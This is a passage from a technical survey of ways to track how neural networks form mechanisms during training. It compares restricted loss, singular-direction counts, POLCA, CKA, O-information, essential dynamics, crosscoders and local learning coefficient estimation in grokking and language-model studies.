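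| Steps relative to onset | Test accuracy | Directions needed (of 128) | Fourier restricted loss | Fourier excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 16% | 28 | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| −500 | 82% | 18 | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 0 | 97% | 16 | 0.12 | 16.2 |

The Fourier restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the onset. The count of directions in this matrix and two others had fallen halfway only 740 to 960 steps before it. Test accuracy had already reached about 60% by then, so it would have been a better early warning than the count. The Fourier excluded loss had risen halfway at roughly the same time as the count fell. The count therefore tracked the removal of the memorised table and missed the earlier growth of the circuit, which the Fourier restricted loss, built with hindsight, did detect.

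This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a restricted loss with k fixed at, say, 10 is a different curve from a count at a fixed tolerance, and it might fall earlier. But the ten strongest directions of an early checkpoint may not belong to the circuit. Early in training, the decomposition mostly reflects the random starting weights. Weight decay took about 4,000 steps to shrink these to 2% of their original size. After that, the table and the circuit share the same matrix, and the decomposition doesn't separate them.

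In the same transformer runs, effective rank dropped early as the starting weights decayed, whether or not the network later grokked. A further drop began at about 34% test accuracy on average and was steepest about 900 steps after the onset. In a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention, the fall came after the onset in all 45 runs. On these tasks, effective rank can therefore be used to confirm generalisation but not to predict it.

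### Choosing k, the basis and the data

A fixed k does not suit every network. The four additional networks that Nanda and colleagues trained used three or four frequencies, so six or eight directions would have been enough for them. The networks they trained with dropout used five to nine frequencies, or up to eighteen directions, so a restricted loss with k = 10 would have removed almost half of the largest mechanism.

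One can let k vary instead. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) keeps the fewest pieces that hold the truncated matrix within a set distance of the original. This needs no data, but it treats large weights as important. Another rule is to cut at a gap in the singular values, where a few large ones are followed by many small ones. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) followed the singular values of an attention matrix in transformers learning to handle nested brackets and to translate commands into actions. The gap between the largest and second-largest was still small when these networks grokked and kept widening long afterwards, so a rule that waits for a gap would have been late.

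Choosing k by accuracy can be misleading. In the network without attention, which had 128 hidden neurons, the number of directions needed to preserve 99% of test accuracy dropped from about 110 to 65 between steps 12,500 and 20,000, while the number needed to reproduce the outputs stayed at about 122. Over the same period, the right answer's typical lead in score over the best wrong answer grew from 0.1 to 0.47, so one could damage the network more before any answer changed. Mehendale and Chopra therefore recommend counting the directions needed to reproduce the outputs, and comparing that count with the count for an untrained or memorising network.

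If the directions come from the final checkpoint, the curve again depends on hindsight, but if they come from the current checkpoint, the basis changes during training. In the network without attention, the 89 strongest directions at the start of training overlapped with the final 89 no more than random ones would (0.775 against 0.773, where 1 means the same subspace). The overlap was only 0.84 at the onset of grokking and reached 0.93 by step 20,000. When the basis changes, a fall in restricted loss can mean either that the mechanism grew or that its directions entered the top k.

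The second possibility is plausible. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a study of grokking and rank, compares how the layers of a network align during training. It finds that the final low-rank solution emerges gradually from the middle ranks, so the top k components chosen early in training would miss it.

The choice of data depends on the question. When a system has no complete grid of inputs, a sample of held-out examples can replace the grid that the Fourier restricted loss used. Reproducing the whole network's outputs is the easier criterion to apply because it needs inputs but no correct answers. However, it tests only whether the kept directions behave like the whole network, so if the network has memorised its examples, the kept directions will reproduce that too.

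### When the strongest directions are the wrong ones

Plain gradient descent on ten examples can change the weights of a layer that acts directly on the inputs along at most ten input directions, so the top ten singular directions may capture everything a network has memorised about those examples. The restricted loss on the training data would then be low even though the network had learned nothing general. Singular directions are computed from the same weights that store the memorised examples, so they don't protect against this as the Fourier frequencies did, and the restricted loss has to be measured on held-out examples.

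Counting directions has the same weakness in some networks. The networks without attention that grokked needed 122 to 127 of their 128 directions to reproduce their outputs. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed 123, and untrained networks needed 116. The contrast was much clearer in the transformers, where the matrices of the seven runs that memorised but never grokked stayed two to nine times wider than those of the runs that grokked.

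A weak direction can also matter more than its size suggests. In the network without attention, keeping only the 65 strongest directions gave 99% test accuracy at step 20,000 but 58% at step 100,000, although the intact network stayed at 100%. Between those steps, the strong directions grew by about half while the other 63 barely changed, so the weak directions' share of the matrix's squared size fell from about 19% to 11%. The weak directions still came to matter more because this network squares the input to each neuron, and squaring a sum produces a cross term (twice the strong part times the weak part) that grows with the strong part. A restricted loss with k fixed at 65 would have risen steeply, as if the mechanism were deteriorating.

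The most difficult case is a mechanism spread thinly over many directions. Xu (2026) argues in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* that grokked transformers have such mechanisms. The networks learned addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97 simultaneously. Xu truncated the changes in the shared layers' weight matrices since the start of training, applying the truncation to all the matrices together. At rank 50, which captured about 88% of the squared change, accuracy was at chance, and it recovered only at around 80 to 100 directions per matrix. By contrast, five principal components of the training path recovered at least 93% of the original accuracy. Xu's companion preprint, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), reports the same pattern for two tasks, with chance accuracy at rank 64 and nearly perfect accuracy at the full rank of 128.

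This seems to contradict Mehendale and Chopra, whose matrices needed only 8 to 13 directions. The tasks and architecture differ, and truncating every matrix at once is harsher than truncating one. But much of the gap may come from the random starting weights. At a weight decay of 1, Xu's smallest network took roughly 25,000 steps to grok, long enough for the decay to remove almost all of them. The change in the weights since the start therefore contains nearly the whole starting matrix with its sign reversed, and a random matrix has no small set of leading directions. Truncating the change leaves some of that starting matrix in the network as noise. Truncating the final weights instead would show whether the mechanism is really spread across so many directions.

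The path basis largely avoids the problem, because the decay of the starting weights is close to a single direction of movement. That may be why the first component accounts for 90 to 97% of the variance of the path. The success of the path basis is less surprising given that Xu fitted the components to checkpoints from the whole run. This also means the components can't be computed until the run finishes. They don't separate the tasks either, since removing any one of the first three destroyed performance on all three tasks.

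### POLCA: splitting the loss by direction and by example

The measures so far give one number for the whole dataset at each checkpoint. If a network acquires many skills at different times, their separate jumps can add up to a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for these jumps with POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), which splits the change in loss by direction in weight space and by individual example.

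1. Build a basis. At each of a series of checkpoints, they compute the direction in which the training loss curves most steeply (the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). They leave out whatever earlier directions already cover and add the new direction to the list.
2. Allocate the loss. For each example x and direction b, they multiply the slope of the example's loss along b by the distance the weights moved along b before the next measurement. They then add a correction for curvature, half the curvature times the distance squared. If the slope is −2, the weights move 0.1 and the curvature is 10, the contribution is −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15. Adding these contributions up over training gives one curve for each example and direction.
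3. Discard directions along which the average loss rose over the run, since these tend to reflect back-and-forth movement and not learning. Along each remaining direction, discard the examples whose loss rose.
4. Cluster the curves that remain, separately for each direction, with an algorithm (HDBSCAN) that groups similar curves and leaves outliers unassigned. Examples in one cluster improved at similar times through the same movement of the weights, which suggests that they depend on the same skill.

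They then locate a breakthrough in each curve, the point where its slope changes most over a fixed window. They call a cluster's breakthrough hidden if its average time falls after the ordinary loss has flattened.

They tried this first on a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They measured it on 5,000 output digits and used 50 directions. They hoped to recover skills corresponding to a digit's position in the answer and whether it needs a carry from the column to its right. Clustering the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the positions but never isolated the digits that needed a carry. The first two POLCA directions produced one cluster of thousands digits and another in which 90% of the digits needed a carry.

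The comparison below uses step 1,000 as the point where the ordinary loss flattens. The middle column gives the largest share of carries in any cluster.

| Curves that go into the clustering | Purest carry cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change along individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
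| POLCA with curvature directions from shuffled checkpoints | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The last column is the stronger evidence. Random directions reveal almost no late breakthroughs, so splitting the loss into many components does not by itself explain the 36%. The purity scores are less convincing because POLCA clusters the digits again for every direction and the table reports the best cluster across all of them, while the ordinary loss is clustered only once. Even random directions reach 90%. The curvature correction adds little, since without it purity is 95% and the late-breakthrough figure is 31%.

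The second model had three layers and about 40 million weights, and it trained on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of these had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. One cluster consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained noun phrases in apposition (a second name for the thing just mentioned). Along the same direction, a third cluster contained similar-looking phrases that were not appositions, such as items in a list. Their loss tended to rise when the loss on the appositions fell, though by less. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only one simple skill, completing nouns that the model's vocabulary splits into several pieces. These examples show what kind of thing POLCA finds in text, but not how many breakthroughs the model went through.

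POLCA comes closer than a restricted loss to finding a mechanism that nobody has named, but prior knowledge still helped shape it. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose both the clustering settings and the curvature basis because they performed best on the addition task, where the skills were known. The grammatical labels cover only patterns in a word and the three before it, and a person refined them by reading examples. The breakthrough rule also finds a point of greatest change in every curve, even one that is only noise, so a late breakthrough means little unless the curve visibly jumps there.

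POLCA also does not remove anything from the network. It attributes a change in loss to a movement of the weights without testing whether removing the direction removes the skill, so it gives weaker evidence than a restricted loss. It can also fail in ways similar to singular directions. A skill that depends on many gently curved directions would show up only weakly in each of them, and Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that one steep direction could mix several concepts.

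The method as Kangaslahti and colleagues ran it also needs the finished run, since the filter compares the first checkpoint with the last. Someone using it during training could build the basis from the checkpoints so far, but would have to keep them all, because tracing a direction found at step 5,000 back to the start requires the weights and slopes at every earlier measurement. In the addition model, they took measurements every 20 steps. They name the frequency of checkpoints and the amount of computation needed to measure curvature as the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models.

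## Comparing internal representations between checkpoints

Representation similarity scores use a network's activations rather than its weights. The usual scores compare which inputs have similar activations in each checkpoint. Comparing neuron by neuron would be misleading, because training can move the same information to different neurons.

### Centred kernel alignment

The most widely used score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put one checkpoint's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and the other's in Y. Subtract each column's average from that column. Linear CKA is then

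CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. X and Y may have different numbers of columns, but their rows must correspond to the same inputs. The score runs from 0 to 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets it as a cosine. XXᵀ and YYᵀ list how similar every pair of inputs is in each checkpoint, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables.

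Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs give the activations (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), which form the rows of X. Both columns average zero, so X needs no centering. XᵀX has 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is √8. If Y is the same set of points rotated by any angle, ‖YᵀX‖² is 8 and CKA is 8/(√8 · √8) = 1. If Y keeps only the first neuron, ‖YᵀX‖² is 4, ‖YᵀY‖ is 2, and CKA is 4/(2√8), or about 0.71. The table adds three more cases.

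| Difference between the two checkpoints | CKA |
|---|---|
| Same two features, rotated | 1 |
| One of two equal features missing | 0.71 |
| One of two equal features duplicated | 0.95 |
| Unrelated third feature of equal size added | 0.82 |
| Feature one tenth the size of the other missing | 0.99995 |

Losing a feature whose size is r times the other's lowers CKA to 1/√(1 + r⁴), so CKA barely changes when the lost feature is small, as in the last row. This is worrying because the next layer may still depend on that feature, since weights ten times as large would fully restore its influence on the output. The same formula applies when a small feature appears, so a new mechanism could determine the network's answers while CKA stays above 0.999.

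CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling, duplication and redundant features among the factors that affect the raw score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

CKA also depends on the number of inputs. For two unrelated sets of random activations, it is roughly p/(p + n), where p is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. With 512 neurons this gives 0.84 on 100 inputs and 0.05 on 10,000, so a high score on a small sample is little evidence that two representations are similar. Corrected estimators exist, such as the one in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), though *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out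 that no estimator of CKA is completely unbiased. For checkpoints of one's own network, the simplest remedy is to use many more inputs than neurons, and the same inputs for every checkpoint.

### Comparing with the final checkpoint or the previous one

Comparing a layer's representations at each checkpoint with those at the final one gives a similarity curve that ends at 1 by construction and shows roughly when the layer settled into its final form. Like the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues, this comparison needs the finished run and can miss structures that form in mid-training and later disappear.

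Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it avoids this and works while training continues, but the scores depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. Suppose a representation changes steadily, with an angle of 8 degrees between the similarity tables of consecutive checkpoints. CKA is then 0.990. Saving another checkpoint halfway gives two angles of 4 degrees and two scores of 0.998, though the network has changed just as much overall. Many researchers save checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, which get longer as training goes on, so scores late in a run can drop even if the network is changing more slowly.

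Converting CKA into an angle (its arccosine) and dividing by the number of training steps between the checkpoints gives a rate of change that is comparable across the run if the change is steady. Random jitter from step to step inflates this rate for closely spaced checkpoints, because it contributes about the same angle regardless of their spacing.

Researchers have used such comparisons in a dispute about grokking. Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network's features stay almost fixed while it memorises (lazy training) and begin to change only when it generalises (rich training). Zheng and colleagues tested this by applying nearly the same formula as CKA to the neural tangent kernel, a table of how similarly small weight changes affect the outputs on each pair of inputs. The table changed considerably before grokking began, which is hard to reconcile with fixed features.

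### Separating the representation from the readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) took this further by treating a network as two parts that learn at different speeds. The encoder is everything before the last linear layer and produces the representation. The readout is the last layer and turns the representation into logits. Chou et al. tracked both parts with four kinds of measure.

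1. Critical dimension measures how easily the classes can be told apart. They project the representation onto randomly chosen directions and find how few are needed for a flat boundary to separate the classes at least half the time. A small number means that the classes are well separated.
2. Four geometric measures describe how the classes are arranged, including the size and dimension of each class's cloud of points, and how far the centres and the spreads of different classes point in the same directions.
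3. Linear probe accuracy is the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder. A gap between the probe and the network's own accuracy points to a poor readout.
4. Alignment with the labels is a CKA score between the representation and a table of which inputs share a label. Under idealised assumptions, its unnormalised numerator is proportional to how fast a new readout would begin to learn.

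They trained a feed-forward network and a transformer, each from three random initializations, on each of three tasks: modular addition, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity (3 relevant positions out of 40). In every combination of task and architecture, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training inputs came before grokking began, as did roughly 5% to 50% of the fall on held-out inputs. They generally define the start of grokking as the point where test accuracy first exceeds 5% of its eventual maximum, so the representation was already improving when test accuracy had barely moved.

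The figures for training inputs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include the period when the network was still fitting its training examples, and even a network that only memorises has to separate the training classes. The held-out figures are better evidence, and at 5% there is almost no early progress to detect. Calculating the percentages also requires the total fall, which is known only after the run has finished.

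The readout moved in a different direction. Before grokking, alignment with the labels was much higher on training inputs than on held-out ones, and the gap closed as the network generalised. Control runs that did not grok had a much smaller gap. Chou and colleagues conclude that grokking occurs when the readout adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder learns features that generalise.

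The same measures cast doubt on the grokking that Liu and colleagues induced on 1,000 MNIST images with enlarged starting weights. Before test accuracy rose, probe accuracy was falling and critical dimension was rising, so training was making the representation worse. Final test accuracy was only about 80%. Chou and colleagues compare this with the 98% a support vector machine (a standard classifier) can reach, which is somewhat unfair because 98% is typical of one trained on all 60,000 images. When they used standard starting weights and 10,000 images, both the delay in test accuracy and the signs of a worsening representation disappeared. Golechha tested the proposed measures on a version of Liu and colleagues' setup, so it is less clear that they would track the growth of a general solution elsewhere.

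Networks with different architectures also came to separate classes well in different ways. In the feed-forward networks, the class centres became more aligned with one another and the spreads became less aligned, while the opposite happened in the transformers. The paper is inconsistent about whether aligned spreads help or hinder separation, so this result is stronger evidence that the architectures differ than it is of how either one works.

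Chou and colleagues claim that their measures need no task-specific analysis, and acknowledge that this makes them harder to interpret than measures derived from a known algorithm. The claim is fair with respect to the mechanism, since the calculation doesn't use frequencies or group representations. But critical dimension, the geometric measures, the probe and the alignment score all need the correct label for each input, and it's less obvious what the classes should be for a system that writes text. The geometric analysis also takes considerable computation for networks this small. It uses about a minute of processor time per checkpoint, or about three hours for a run with 200 checkpoints, while the shortest training runs took one to five minutes on a graphics processor.

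Early in language-model training, the readout can develop more slowly than the representations it reads. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. They gave the models sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether they preferred "are" to "is". At step 512, 0.4% of the way through training, a probe on the hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Readouts taken from other intermediate checkpoints did no better.

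They then trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the outputs caught up with the hidden states sooner, and the final losses differed by at most 0.06. They ran each setting only once, but a progress measure that reads the hidden states may anticipate behaviour partly because the last layer's learning rate is low. Researchers dating a mechanism's formation should therefore report a probe's results alongside the network's own accuracy. They should also run the probe at initialisation to find out how much it can decode before any training.

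### Synergy between neurons

An earlier attempt to measure representations without knowing the algorithm looked at how neurons share information. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, used a quantity called O-information. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σ [H(variable j) − H(all except j)],

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Three copies of one fair coin have Ω = 1, and positive values mean redundancy, in which the variables repeat one another. If two coins are independent and a third variable records whether they match, Ω is −1. Negative values mean synergy, in which the group holds information that no pair of its members holds.

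Clauw and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97, with five random starts per setting. They could not search every subset of the 250 neurons, so they clustered the neurons into 10 groups, which leaves 1,013 subsets of two or more groups. At each point in training, they took the lowest Ω across these subsets as the synergy score and the highest as the redundancy score.

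With a weight decay of 0.1, Clauw and colleagues distinguished five phases. Synergy was low at first, rose, fell along with redundancy, rose again, and finally declined as test accuracy improved. With a weight decay of 2, the first rise led straight to generalisation. An early peak in synergy occurred in the settings that later grokked, but synergy was lower when the weight decay was 10 or 50 and the networks never generalised. Varying the scale of the initial weights gave a similar result. The evidence covers only a few settings on one task, and Clauw and colleagues say it needs more models and statistical tests. The peak would also be hard to use during training, because it can be recognised only after synergy has fallen.

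Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic neurons caused generalisation by training them alone, with all other neurons set to zero. At a weight decay of 2, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the full one. But the remaining neurons performed similarly when trained alone, which considerably weakens the evidence that the synergistic neurons were responsible. They suspect their clustering was too crude to pick out the right group.

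They named transformers, sparse parity and MNIST as next steps, along with scaling O-information to larger networks. Chou and colleagues have since studied all three settings, but with their own measures. They describe O-information as effective at detecting grokking but lacking a theory of why generalisation is delayed.

### Essential dynamics

The measures so far reduce each checkpoint, or each pair of checkpoints, to a few numbers. In essential dynamics, researchers instead plot the whole run as a curve and look for places where it turns. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) takes the name from protein research, which uses the same technique to study how molecules move.

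1. Choose a fixed set of inputs. At each checkpoint, record the network's outputs on all of them as one long list of numbers. No correct answers are needed.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these lists, as Xu did to the weights.
3. Plot the checkpoints along the top three directions, two at a time, and smooth the points into curves.
4. Look for turning points, which are of two kinds. At a cusp, the curve slows to a stop and leaves in a new direction. At a vertex, it briefly follows a circle around a fixed point.

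To find vertices, the researchers fit a circle to the curve at each moment and look for places where many neighbouring moments share almost the same circle, which means the curve is circling a point. They count a turning point as meaningful only if every pair of directions shows a cusp or a vertex at the same step and around the same point. They call such a point a form.

Hoogland and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters trained on text, and to a transformer with about 50,000 parameters trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The language model had two forms, near steps 7,000 and 17,700. The first corresponds to learning when a word is complete, and the second to induction, which is continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. One of the regression runs had four forms, the last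 near step 169,000. They used the forms to corroborate stage boundaries they had located with the LLC.

The requirement that turning points coincide matters because the projections of a random walk are also smooth curves with bends. In a space with many dimensions, a random walk sampled at even intervals has about 61%, 15% and 7% of its variance in the first three principal components. The language model's shares were similar, at 56%, 15% and 7%. A high share of variance in a few directions is therefore not evidence of orderly development, and neither is a single bend. The regression model's shares, 65%, 8% and 5%, look less like those of a random walk.

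Essential dynamics is also harder to use for monitoring because its directions come from the whole run, so adding checkpoints changes how earlier ones appear. It also tracks outputs rather than internal activations, so it can't detect a mechanism that hasn't yet affected the outputs. It can still reveal changes that the average loss hides, since a network can get better on some inputs and worse on others while the average barely changes. Sparse checkpoints can make a smooth turn look sharp. Olsson and colleagues used the same kind of plot in 2022 on transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, and a turn that Hoogland and colleagues later found to be a smooth vertex appeared as a sharp corner because there were fewer checkpoints.

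### Following features with shared dictionaries

A turning point or a drop in CKA shows when a model changed but little about what changed. Sparse autoencoders give more detail by learning a dictionary of directions, usually called features, and approximating each activation with a few of them. Researchers can often guess what a feature responds to by reading the inputs that activate it most. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint does not work well for following development, because each dictionary numbers its features differently and autoencoders with different random initializations learn partly different features.

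A crosscoder solves the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Each input has one code, which gives the strength of each feature, and each feature has a separate vector at every checkpoint. If a feature's vector has almost no length at an early checkpoint and substantial length at a later one, the feature emerged in between, and researchers can detect this without naming the feature in advance.

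*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. Some features belonged to one checkpoint and others to two or all three. One early feature responded to the word fragment "ans", as in "vans". Another, shared by the checkpoints after 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens, responded to singular nouns for women. Over training, features moved from specific tokens towards more abstract categories. This continued after accuracy had levelled off, so behaviour would not have revealed it. The spacing of checkpoints again affected the results. When checkpoints were far apart, replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by about 0.35, compared with less than 0.2 in most other cases, and more features in the dictionary went unused.

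He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activations, using the rows of the readout matrix (one per vocabulary token) at 32 checkpoints. This approach needs no text and covers every token, including rare ones. The dictionaries captured 81% to 92% of the variance, with each row using about 1% to 2% of the features.

To find out when the readout changed most, they combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the features' directions rotated. They then repeated this after shifting each measure in time independently, so that any coincidence between measures was accidental, and compared the results. In all three Pythia models the largest change came between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, and was unlikely to be accidental (p = 0.005 for two models and 0.04 for the third). In OLMo-2-7B the largest change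 came at a similar fraction of training but did not pass the test (p = 0.12). This kind of comparison would improve most of the measures above, including CKA between neighbouring checkpoints, because any curve has a largest change somewhere, even if only by chance.

They also directly tested the eight features that contributed most to choosing between singular and plural verbs in the hidden states of the 1-billion-parameter model at step 1,000, when read through a reconstruction of the final readout. Removing these features lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, about chance, while keeping only them gave 94%. These two tests resemble excluded and restricted loss, but selecting the features required a named task with known answers.

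The main change appeared at a consistent time across dictionaries, but the histories of individual features varied. Of 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia models, 20 placed the change in the same window and the other placed it in the next window over. A dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model classed 24% of features as appearing early and then fading, compared with 0.02% for one fitted only from step 256 onward. A feature's apparent history therefore depends heavily on which checkpoints the researchers include. Someone using a crosscoder during training would have to refit it as new checkpoints arrived, and each refit could produce a different set of features, which would bring back the matching problem that the shared dictionary was supposed to solve.

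## Estimating the local learning coefficient during training

A crosscoder is hard to use on an unfinished run because refitting it as checkpoints arrive can change its features. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids this problem because each estimate needs only one checkpoint and the training data. It measures how freely the weights around a checkpoint can vary before the loss rises. The LLC is precisely defined, but estimating it for a real network requires random sampling with several settings, and poor settings can produce a curve that reflects the sampler more than the network.

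### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Suppose that training has reached weights w* at a local minimum, so that no nearby weights have a lower loss. Choose a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory (the study of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function), proved that as ε shrinks this volume follows the law

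V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from a whole model to the neighbourhood of one set of weights.

Losses that depend on only two weights show where the exponent comes from. In the table, both weights lie between −1 and 1, so they range over a square of area 4.

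| Loss | Low-loss region | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc of radius √ε | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁² | strip of width 2√ε | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1.26 | 0.4 | 1/4 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller divides the area by 100^λ, which is 100 in the first row, 10 in the second and about 3.2 in the third. A direction in which the loss is quadratic adds 1/2 to λ, a quartic direction adds 1/4, and an unused weight, such as w₂ in the last two rows, adds nothing. When the loss is quadratic in all d weights, λ is d/2. So the LLC is like half the parameter count, except that some parameters count for less or not at all. It is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

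The logarithmic factor appears when degenerate directions meet. For the loss w₁²w₂², the low-loss region is a cross with an area of 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The logarithm changes slowly, so the power of ε matters much more when ε is small.

Curvature, usually measured with the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), doesn't capture some of these differences. The second derivative of w₁⁴ is 12w₁², which is zero at the minimum, just as it is for a weight that the network never uses. A measure based on the Hessian at the minimum therefore can't distinguish a quartic direction from a flat one. Curvature can also differ when the LLC doesn't. The Hessian trace (the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight) is 400 for 100w₁² + 100w₂² and 4 for w₁² + w₂², but both have an LLC of 1, because steeper sides lower the constant c without changing the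 exponent. For this reason, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) advises against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant can change the weight norm, but it doesn't change the LLC. This rescaling is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so it stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but not λ.

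A low LLC doesn't mean that the learned function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues make the point with a model that has a single weight,

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes the identity at w = 1, where the LLC is 1/2. It computes the lookup table at w = 0, where the LLC is only 1/16 because w⁸ hardly changes near zero. The LLC measures how precisely one has to set this model's weights to get the function, and another architecture might rank the two functions the other way round. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, mentions such a case without giving the data. On a sine-wave task, a wide network chosen to represent memorisation had a lower LLC than a linear model on sine waves that represented generalisation.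 Comparisons are safest between checkpoints of one network.

The coefficient can also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ at the point w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, a small neighbourhood gives λ = 1/2, because only w₁ affects the loss to leading order there. A neighbourhood wide enough to include points with w₂ = 0 gives λ = 1/4. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the coefficient, because a region's coefficient is the lowest at any point in it.

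### Free energy and switches between solutions

The LLC's importance for learning comes from a result about Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, called the posterior, and settings that fit the data well get more probability. The free energy of a region U of weight space is the negative logarithm of the region's share, before normalisation:

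F(U) = −ln ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ n L(w*) + λ ln n.

The integral runs over U. Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss on them, and φ is the learner's prior distribution. Regions with low free energy hold most of the probability.

The two terms trade fit against complexity, and the balance shifts towards fit as data accumulate. Suppose solution B has a training loss 0.05 lower than solution A but an LLC 20 higher. B has the lower free energy once 0.05n exceeds 20 ln n, at about 3,230 examples. The formula gives posterior odds of about e⁵² to 1 for A at 2,000 examples and about e⁸⁰ to 1 for B at 5,000, so the posterior moves abruptly from A to B even though the data grow smoothly. In grokking, the memorised and general solutions both have a training loss near zero, so they differ mainly in the λ ln n term, and the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC.

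However, the formula describes Bayesian learning as the amount of data grows, while grokking happens on a fixed training set as an optimiser updates the weights. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use the theory to rank solutions and use separate experiments to study when training moves between them. They justify the Bayesian view on the grounds that noisy gradient descent with a constant step size can often be approximated by sampling from a posterior-like distribution. Hoogland and colleagues call the link between Bayesian learning and training an analogy. They cite work by Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, in which both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the switches. So it is reasonable to expect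 the LLC to change when a network changes solutions, but the formula does not predict at which training step this will happen.

### The estimator and the sampler

Measuring V(ε) directly is hopeless for a network with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the checkpoint and find how much higher their loss is on average:

λ̂ = nβ · [average of L(w) over the sampled weights − L(w*)].

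Here β is an inverse temperature, which Lau and colleagues set to 1/ln n. The samples come from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²),

in which the first term favours weights with a low loss and the second, the localisation term, keeps the samples near the checkpoint.

This recovers the exponent because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ and the localisation is weak, the integral of exp(−nβ[L(w) − L(w*)]) is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ). The average excess loss is minus the derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to nβ, which equals λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. Each quadratic direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), and each quartic direction by 1/(4nβ).

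With 1,000 training examples and β = 1/ln 1,000, nβ is 1,000/6.908, or about 144.8. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.02 higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate is 144.8 × 0.02 ≈ 2.9, close to the 3 that six quadratic directions would give.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise.

1. Start from a copy of the checkpoint's weights.
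2. Draw a small batch of training examples, compute the loss and its gradient, and record the loss.
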